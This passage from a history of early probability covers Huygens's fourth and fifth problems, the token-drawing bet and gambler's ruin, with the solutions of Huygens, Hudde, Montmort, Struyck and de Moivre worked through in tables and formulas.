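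If four white tokens also win, the C(4, 4) × C(8, 3) = 56 selections with four white and three black bring the total to 336. The probability rises to 336/792, or 14/33, which gives Hudde's ratio of 14 to 19. Montmort adds this result in a remark, and Struyck gives both results. The second reading raises A's probability of winning from about 0.354 to 0.424, so the choice of reading matters much more here than in Problem II.

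Huygens needed 19 calculations to get 35 to 64. As with the piquet bet, he supposed that A takes the tokens one at a time, which does not change the chances. He began with A holding six tokens. If three are white and three black, one white and five black remain, and A needs a black one, so the bet is worth 5/6. If two are white and four black, A needs a white one, and two of the remaining six are white, so the bet is worth 1/3. If A holds five tokens, two white and three black, then two of the seven left lead to the position worth 5/6 and five to the one worth 1/3. The value is (2 × 5/6 + 5 × 1/3)/7, or 10/21. Continuing in this way gives the following values.

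| Tokens drawn so far | No white | One white | Two white | Three white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 5 | – | 1/7 | 10/21 | 5/7 |
| 4 | 1/14 | 15/56 | 15/28 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 10/63 | 5/14 | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| 2 | 5/21 | 5/12 | 5/9 | – |
| 1 | 10/33 | 5/11 | – | – |
| 0 | 35/99 | – | – | – |

The dashes mark positions that are impossible or in which A can no longer win. Unlike the direct count, the table shows what the bet is worth at every stage. If the players stop after four tokens, two of them white, A should get 15/28 of the stake. Finding this share with combinations would require a new count.

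But the method is slow, and an error in one entry carries into every entry that depends on it. Huygens checked his result by considering the five tokens left behind. If A draws exactly three white tokens, exactly one of those five must be white, and solving this version of the problem that way takes nine calculations instead of 19. He did the same for Hudde's reading, in which at least four of the five tokens left behind must be black, and needed only eight calculations.

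In an earlier attempt in the same notebook, the editors of Huygens's notes found that he had written 3/7 instead of 1/7 for the position with one white token and four black. He therefore got a wrong final answer, which he marked *misrekent* ("miscalculated"). He had let A win as soon as A had a third white token, whatever came afterwards, which is Hudde's reading. Without the slip, he would have arrived at 14 to 19.

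Huygens had done the same with Fermat's piquet question in 1656, where he took a player to have won on getting a third ace, even though the fourth might still turn up. Hudde had therefore read both of the problems they disagreed about as Huygens had read very similar ones of Fermat's. Huygens eventually added the words *en niet meer* ("and no more") to the statement of Problem IV in his notes.

The piquet question also shows how quickly the work of a backward calculation grows, since drawing twelve cards from 36 gives 30 positions to value. It can be solved by counting instead. If the pack is laid out in 36 places, with the player's hand in the first twelve, the four aces can occupy C(36, 4) = 58905 sets of places. Exactly three aces are in the hand in C(12, 3) × 24 = 5280 cases, and all four in C(12, 4) = 495. The probability of at least three aces is therefore 5775/58905, or 5/51.

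Korteweg, in his introduction to Huygens's treatise, concludes from the few hints about method in Hudde's letters that Hudde seems to have worked much as Huygens did. The method changed in the books of the early eighteenth century, where Montmort, de Moivre and Struyck all used combinations for Problem IV. Todhunter notes that Bernoulli postponed the problem from his commentary on Huygens to the third part of *Ars Conjectandi*, after he had explained the theory of combinations in the second.

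Montmort used combinations for Problems III and IV but still solved the other three with equations like those of Huygens, because counting works most easily when the draws come to a definite end and one can list a fixed number of equally likely arrangements. A dice game with no last throw has no such list, and neither does Problem II if the players put their tokens back.

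## The fifth problem, or gambler's ruin

Problem V also has no limit on the number of throws, since A and B can pass tokens back and forth for any length of time before one of them holds all 24. Mathematicians later named it gambler's ruin. Huygens answered it in two weeks with a short general rule, but the first satisfactory published proof that the rule holds for any number of tokens is de Moivre's, from 1711.

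### Pascal's game

The version that Carcavi sent to Huygens on 28 September 1656 uses points instead of tokens. A third person throws three dice for two players, who are each trying to reach 12 points. One player scores a point when the total is 11, and the other when it is 14. But if the opponent has any points, the player who scores takes one away instead of adding one, so only one of them can have points at any time.

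Carcavi worked through a sample game to the end. The table compares his scores with an ordinary count of the throws and with the tokens in the printed version. As in Huygens's treatise, B gains on a throw of 11 and A on a throw of 14.

| Throws | Pascal's points, B and A | Number of 11s and 14s so far | Tokens held by B and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 12 and 12 |
| Six 11s | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 18 and 6 |
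| Three 14s | 3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 15 and 9 |
| Six 14s | 0 and 3 | 6 and 9 | 9 and 15 |
| Eight 14s | 0 and 11 | 6 and 17 | 1 and 23 |
| Four 11s | 0 and 7 | 10 and 17 | 5 and 19 |
| Five 14s | 0 and 12 | 10 and 22 | 0 and 24 |

Pascal's score is the leader's lead. In the token game, the leader holds 12 tokens plus the lead, and the other player holds 12 minus the lead, so both games end when one player is 12 ahead. Huygens saw this when he read Carcavi's letter. In his reply of 12 October he described the game in another way, in which both players keep all their points and the first to lead by 12 wins.

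The odds depend heavily on the rule that the winner must be 12 ahead. In the first edition of his book, Montmort instead had the players take tokens from a common supply of 24, and the first to get 12 won. Johann Bernoulli told him in March 1710 that this was an entirely different problem. The ratio of B's chances to A's is then the sum of the first twelve terms in the expansion of (9 + 5)²³ to the sum of the last twelve. Bernoulli left the arithmetic to Montmort as an exercise in patience, and Montmort declined to do it. The odds are a little under 12 to 1 in B's favour, compared with almost 1157 to 1 in Huygens's game.

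Montmort's answer was still correct because his equations followed Huygens's rules, not his own statement of the problem. He explained that he had translated the Latin again just before printing, found it obscure, and no longer remembered how he had solved the problem.

### The rule of powers

Fermat had placed the odds in B's favour between 1156 and 1157 to 1. Pascal then gave Carcavi the exact figures, to show that he had solved the problem before proposing it:

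150094635296999121 to 129746337890625

These are 27¹² and 15¹², the twelfth powers of the numbers of cases for 11 and 14. According to Carcavi, Pascal and Fermat both had proofs, apparently by different methods. Neither proof survives. Pascal had not reduced his figures to lowest terms, which may be a small clue to his method. He probably knew that the answer was a ratio of powers and applied this directly to the numbers of cases.

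Huygens's rule is to take the numbers of cases for the two totals, or any smaller numbers in the same ratio, and raise each to the power of the lead needed to win. Since 27 to 15 is the same as 9 to 5, the ratio of B's chances to A's is

9¹² to 5¹², which is the printed answer

Pascal's numbers are both 3¹² times as large. Huygens gave two more examples. If the totals are 10 and 13 and the winner must lead by 10, the ratio is 9¹⁰ to 7¹⁰. If the totals are 13 and 17 and the winner must lead by 12, it is 7¹² to 1, or 13841287201 to 1, which he admitted would look strange at first.

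He added that the method he had used to find the rule also gave him a proof, though a long one. Mylon thought the rule hardly needed a proof. In March 1657 he wrote that it seemed very reasonable, because the advantage on the first throw is 9 to 5 and one multiplies it twelve times when playing to 12. As stated, his argument covers only a game in which one player wins twelve tokens in a row.

### Two, three and four tokens

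In 174 of the 216 cases the total is neither 11 nor 14 and no token changes hands, so these throws can be ignored. On each of the remaining, decisive throws, B wins a token with probability p = 9/14 and A with probability q = 5/14.

In 1665 Hudde worked out the case where each player starts with three tokens, in notes that Pulskamp translated as *Appendices to Correspondence with Huygens* (2009). He wrote an equation for each number of tokens a player could hold and solved the equations by substitution. He found that with one, two and three tokens each, the players' chances of winning the game were in the ratio of the first, second and third powers of their chances of winning a token on a throw, and he inferred that the pattern continued for larger numbers of tokens.

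Huygens tried to do better in August 1676. He began with a game to a lead of two. Let x be B's probability of winning when the players are level. After two decisive throws, B has won with probability p², A has won with probability q², and otherwise they are level again. Therefore

x = p² + 2pqx

Since p + q = 1, 1 − 2pq equals p² + q², so x = p²/(p² + q²). The ratio of B's chances to A's is p² to q², or 81 to 25. Huygens drew the possible results as branches on loose sheets, and Basulto Santos and Pérez Hidalgo report that historians regard these drawings as the first probability trees.

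For a lead of four, he skipped the odd-numbered leads. From a level score, one of the players must first get two ahead, and B's and A's chances of doing so are in the ratio p² to q². The leader then either gains two more and wins or loses two and is level again, and the chances that B or A gains those two points are in the same ratio. The game is therefore the same as the game for a lead of two, with p² and q² in place of p and q, and the answer is p⁴ to q⁴. Repeating the step gives p⁸ to q⁸ for a lead of eight.

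A lead of three takes more work. After the first decisive throw, one player is one ahead. If this is B, the next two-point change either gives B the game or puts A one ahead. If it is A, the next two-point change either gives A the game or puts B one ahead. Two-point changes favour B by 81 to 25, so each goes B's way with probability 81/106. Let u be B's probability of winning when B is one ahead and v when A is. Then

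u = 81/106 + (25/106)v, and v = (81/106)u

These equations give u = 8586/9211 and v = 6561/9211. At the start B has 9 chances of u and 5 of v, so B's chance of winning is (9u + 5v)/14 = 729/854. The ratio of B's chance to A's is therefore 729 to 125, or 9³ to 5³.

Huygens could now prove the answer he had printed in 1657. Doubling a lead of three gives six, and doubling again gives twelve. More generally, if the rule holds for two numbers, it holds for their product, because one can treat a lead of the first number as a single step in a game won by a lead of the second.

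This does not help with prime numbers, since 5, 7, 11 and every later prime each need their own set of equations. In 1676 Huygens remarked that the calculation for five was somewhat longer than for three, and that he did not yet see how to conclude that the ratio was always a ratio of powers. Twenty years earlier he had told Carcavi that he had a proof. Either he had since lost it or, more likely, he had become stricter about what counted as a proof.

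### From worked cases to a proof

Jacob Bernoulli inferred the rule from the cases he had solved, then offered a general argument for readers who would not accept the inference. The editors of Huygens's works, in their notes to his sheets, call this argument vague and refuse to count it as a proof. Hudde had likewise solved a few cases and noticed a pattern in 1665, and Huygens had found that insufficient.

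Montmort avoided the general question and solved the case of twelve. A player who is still in the game can hold anything from 1 to 23 tokens, so there are 22 positions besides the starting one, and he wrote an equation for each. If x, y and z are B's shares of the stake when he holds 12, 13 and 14 tokens, for example, then

14y = 9z + 5x

Montmort eliminated the unknowns from both ends until only the starting position was left. Near the end he had 31381059609, which is 9¹¹, but he did not notice the powers until Johann Bernoulli pointed them out in 1710.

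Struyck used the same equations but looked at the differences between the shares. He left the size of the stake open and supposed that B's position is worth 1 florin with one piece of money, his version of the token, and nothing with no pieces. With one piece, B has 9 chances in 14 of going to two pieces and 5 of going to none, so two pieces must be worth 14/9 florins, which is 5/9 of a florin more than one piece. By the same calculation, the third piece adds 25/81 and the fourth 125/729.

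Each increase is 5/9 of the one before. The reason is that the value of any position is the average of the two next to it, with weights 9 and 5. Nine times the step up must therefore equal five times the step down. B's share with 12 pieces is the sum of the first 12 increases, and the whole stake is the sum of all 24. As a fraction of the stake, B's share is

(1 − (5/9)¹²)/(1 − (5/9)²⁴) = 1/(1 + (5/9)¹²) = 9¹²/(9¹² + 5¹²)

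The same proof works for any number in place of 12. It is perhaps the most natural of the early proofs, because it starts from Huygens's rule for the value of a chance and needs only one extra observation.

### De Moivre's unequal tokens

De Moivre had already found a proof that doesn't need a separate equation for each position. He gives the tokens fictitious values chosen so that each bet is fair. These values don't affect the dice, so each player's chance of winning all the tokens stays the same.

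Suppose that A and B have three tokens each, laid in a row with A's on the left and B's on the right. Each token after the leftmost is worth 9/5 as much as the one to its left. If the leftmost is worth 3125, all the values are whole numbers.

| | A's tokens | B's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Values from left to right | 3125, 5625, 10125 | 18225, 32805, 59049 |
| Total | 18875 | 110079 |

The players always stake the two tokens on either side of the boundary between them. On the first decisive throw, A has 5 chances of gaining 18225 and 9 chances of losing 10125. Both products are 91125, so the bet is fair. The winner takes the other's token, which moves the boundary one place along the row. The two tokens at each new boundary are also in the ratio 5 to 9, so every later bet is fair too.

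If all the bets are fair, the whole game should be fair. A either gains B's 110079 or loses his own 18875, so for his expected gain to be zero, the ratio of his chance of winning to B's must be 18875 to 110079, which reduces to 5³ to 9³. With 12 tokens each, every token of B's is worth (9/5)¹² times the one in the same place in A's half of the row. B's total is therefore (9/5)¹² times A's, and the ratio of A's chances to B's is 5¹² to 9¹². In general, if B wins a decisive throw with probability p and A with probability q, and each starts with n tokens, the ratio of B's chances to A's is pⁿ to qⁿ.

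The step from single bets to the whole game needs an assumption, much as Huygens's Proposition III did when he combined several fair agreements. A series of fair bets is always fair if it stops after a fixed number of bets, but not necessarily if the players can go on as long as they like. Someone who bets on a fair coin and doubles the bet after every loss will eventually finish one unit ahead if he has unlimited credit.

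The expectation argument works for De Moivre's game because a player can never hold more than the total value of the tokens, and the probability that play continues shrinks to zero. With 24 tokens, a player who won the next 23 decisive throws would finish the game from any position, and this has a small but fixed probability in every run of 23. After any given number of throws, A's expected holding still equals what he started with. As the number of throws grows, the part of that expectation that comes from unfinished games shrinks to zero, which leaves only the two final results.

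The editors of Huygens's works accept this as a rigorous general solution and call it extremely ingenious but quite artificial. It is less obvious than Struyck's, and it supports a complaint in de Moivre's preface that Huygens and Montmort had made their calculations too intricate by using so many unknowns. Montmort resented the remark. He replied in a letter of September 1712, in Montmort and Bernoulli's *On Moivre's Doctrine of Chances*, that he had treated Huygens's five problems briefly only because they were so easy. He also noticed that de Moivre had caught his misstatement of the fifth problem.

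### Unequal holdings

The players need not start level. If one has m tokens and the other n, and the player with m wins a decisive throw with probability p and loses it with probability q, that player's probability of getting all the tokens is

(1 − (q/p)^m)/(1 − (q/p)^(m+n))

This follows from Struyck's argument, with m increases in the player's share and m + n in the whole stake. De Moivre's argument also gives it, by comparing the total values of the tokens on each side. Nicolas Bernoulli, a nephew of Jacob and Johann, sent Montmort an equivalent formula on 26 February 1711. He derived it from a more complicated formula for the chance of winning within a given number of throws, by letting that number become infinite.

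When p and q are equal, the formula gives 0/0, but Struyck's method still works. Each token then adds the same amount to the player's probability of winning, so that probability is m/(m + n).

Struyck gives an example in which the player with less money has the better odds on each throw. A has two pieces and B has five, and they throw two dice. A gains a piece on 11, which has two cases, and loses one on 12, which has one. Each additional piece now adds half as much to A's share as the one before, so if the first is worth 1 florin, two are worth 1 1/2 florins and all seven 1 63/64. A's probability of winning is 96/127, which gives odds of 96 to 31, a little better than 3 to 1. If the throws were even, the odds would be 2 to 5.

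The formula also explains the name gambler's ruin. If n grows without limit while m stays the same, the probability of winning everything shrinks to zero unless p is greater than q. A gambler with no advantage who keeps playing against an opponent with unlimited money is therefore certain to be ruined.

Modern textbooks usually treat the equations as a single difference equation. Pulskamp (2009) does this for Problem V in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*. If u(n) is A's probability of winning with n tokens, then 14u(n) = 5u(n + 1) + 9u(n − 1), and every solution has the form a + b(9/5)ⁿ. The conditions u(0) = 0 and u(24) = 1 determine a and b, which again gives u(12) = 5¹²/(9¹² + 5¹²). The powers of 9/5 in this solution are the values of de Moivre's tokens.

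### Why the odds become so long

Mylon's remark about multiplying 9 to 5 twelve times can be turned into a proof. Take any game that B wins. B has won 12 more decisive throws than A, so if A has won k of them, B has won 12 + k. Reversing the result of every decisive throw gives a game of the same length that A wins. The two games have probabilities

p^(12+k) × q^k and q^(12+k) × p^k

Their ratio is (p/q)¹², whatever k is. Each game that B wins pairs in this way with one that A wins, so A's and B's total probabilities of winning are in the same ratio, 9¹² to 5¹².

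Tokens passed back and forth cancel out, however long play lasts, so A still has to win 12 more throws than B with the odds against him on each. Doubling the number of tokens each player starts with squares the odds in B's favour, which are 1.8 to 1 with one token each, about 5.8 to 1 with three, about 34 to 1 with six, and about 1157 to 1 with twelve.

The editors of Huygens's works thought that a rigorous proof for every number was difficult with the mathematics of his time. The pairing argument makes this doubtful, at least when the players start level. The argument requires summing over infinitely many possible games, but Jacob Bernoulli was already using infinite sums for games of chance in the 1680s.

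The rule does not give the length of the game. De Moivre treats that question in *The Doctrine of Chances* under the name "Duration of Play". By 1711, Nicolas Bernoulli had found that two equally matched players with twelve tokens each are more likely than not to finish within 110 throws, but not within 108.
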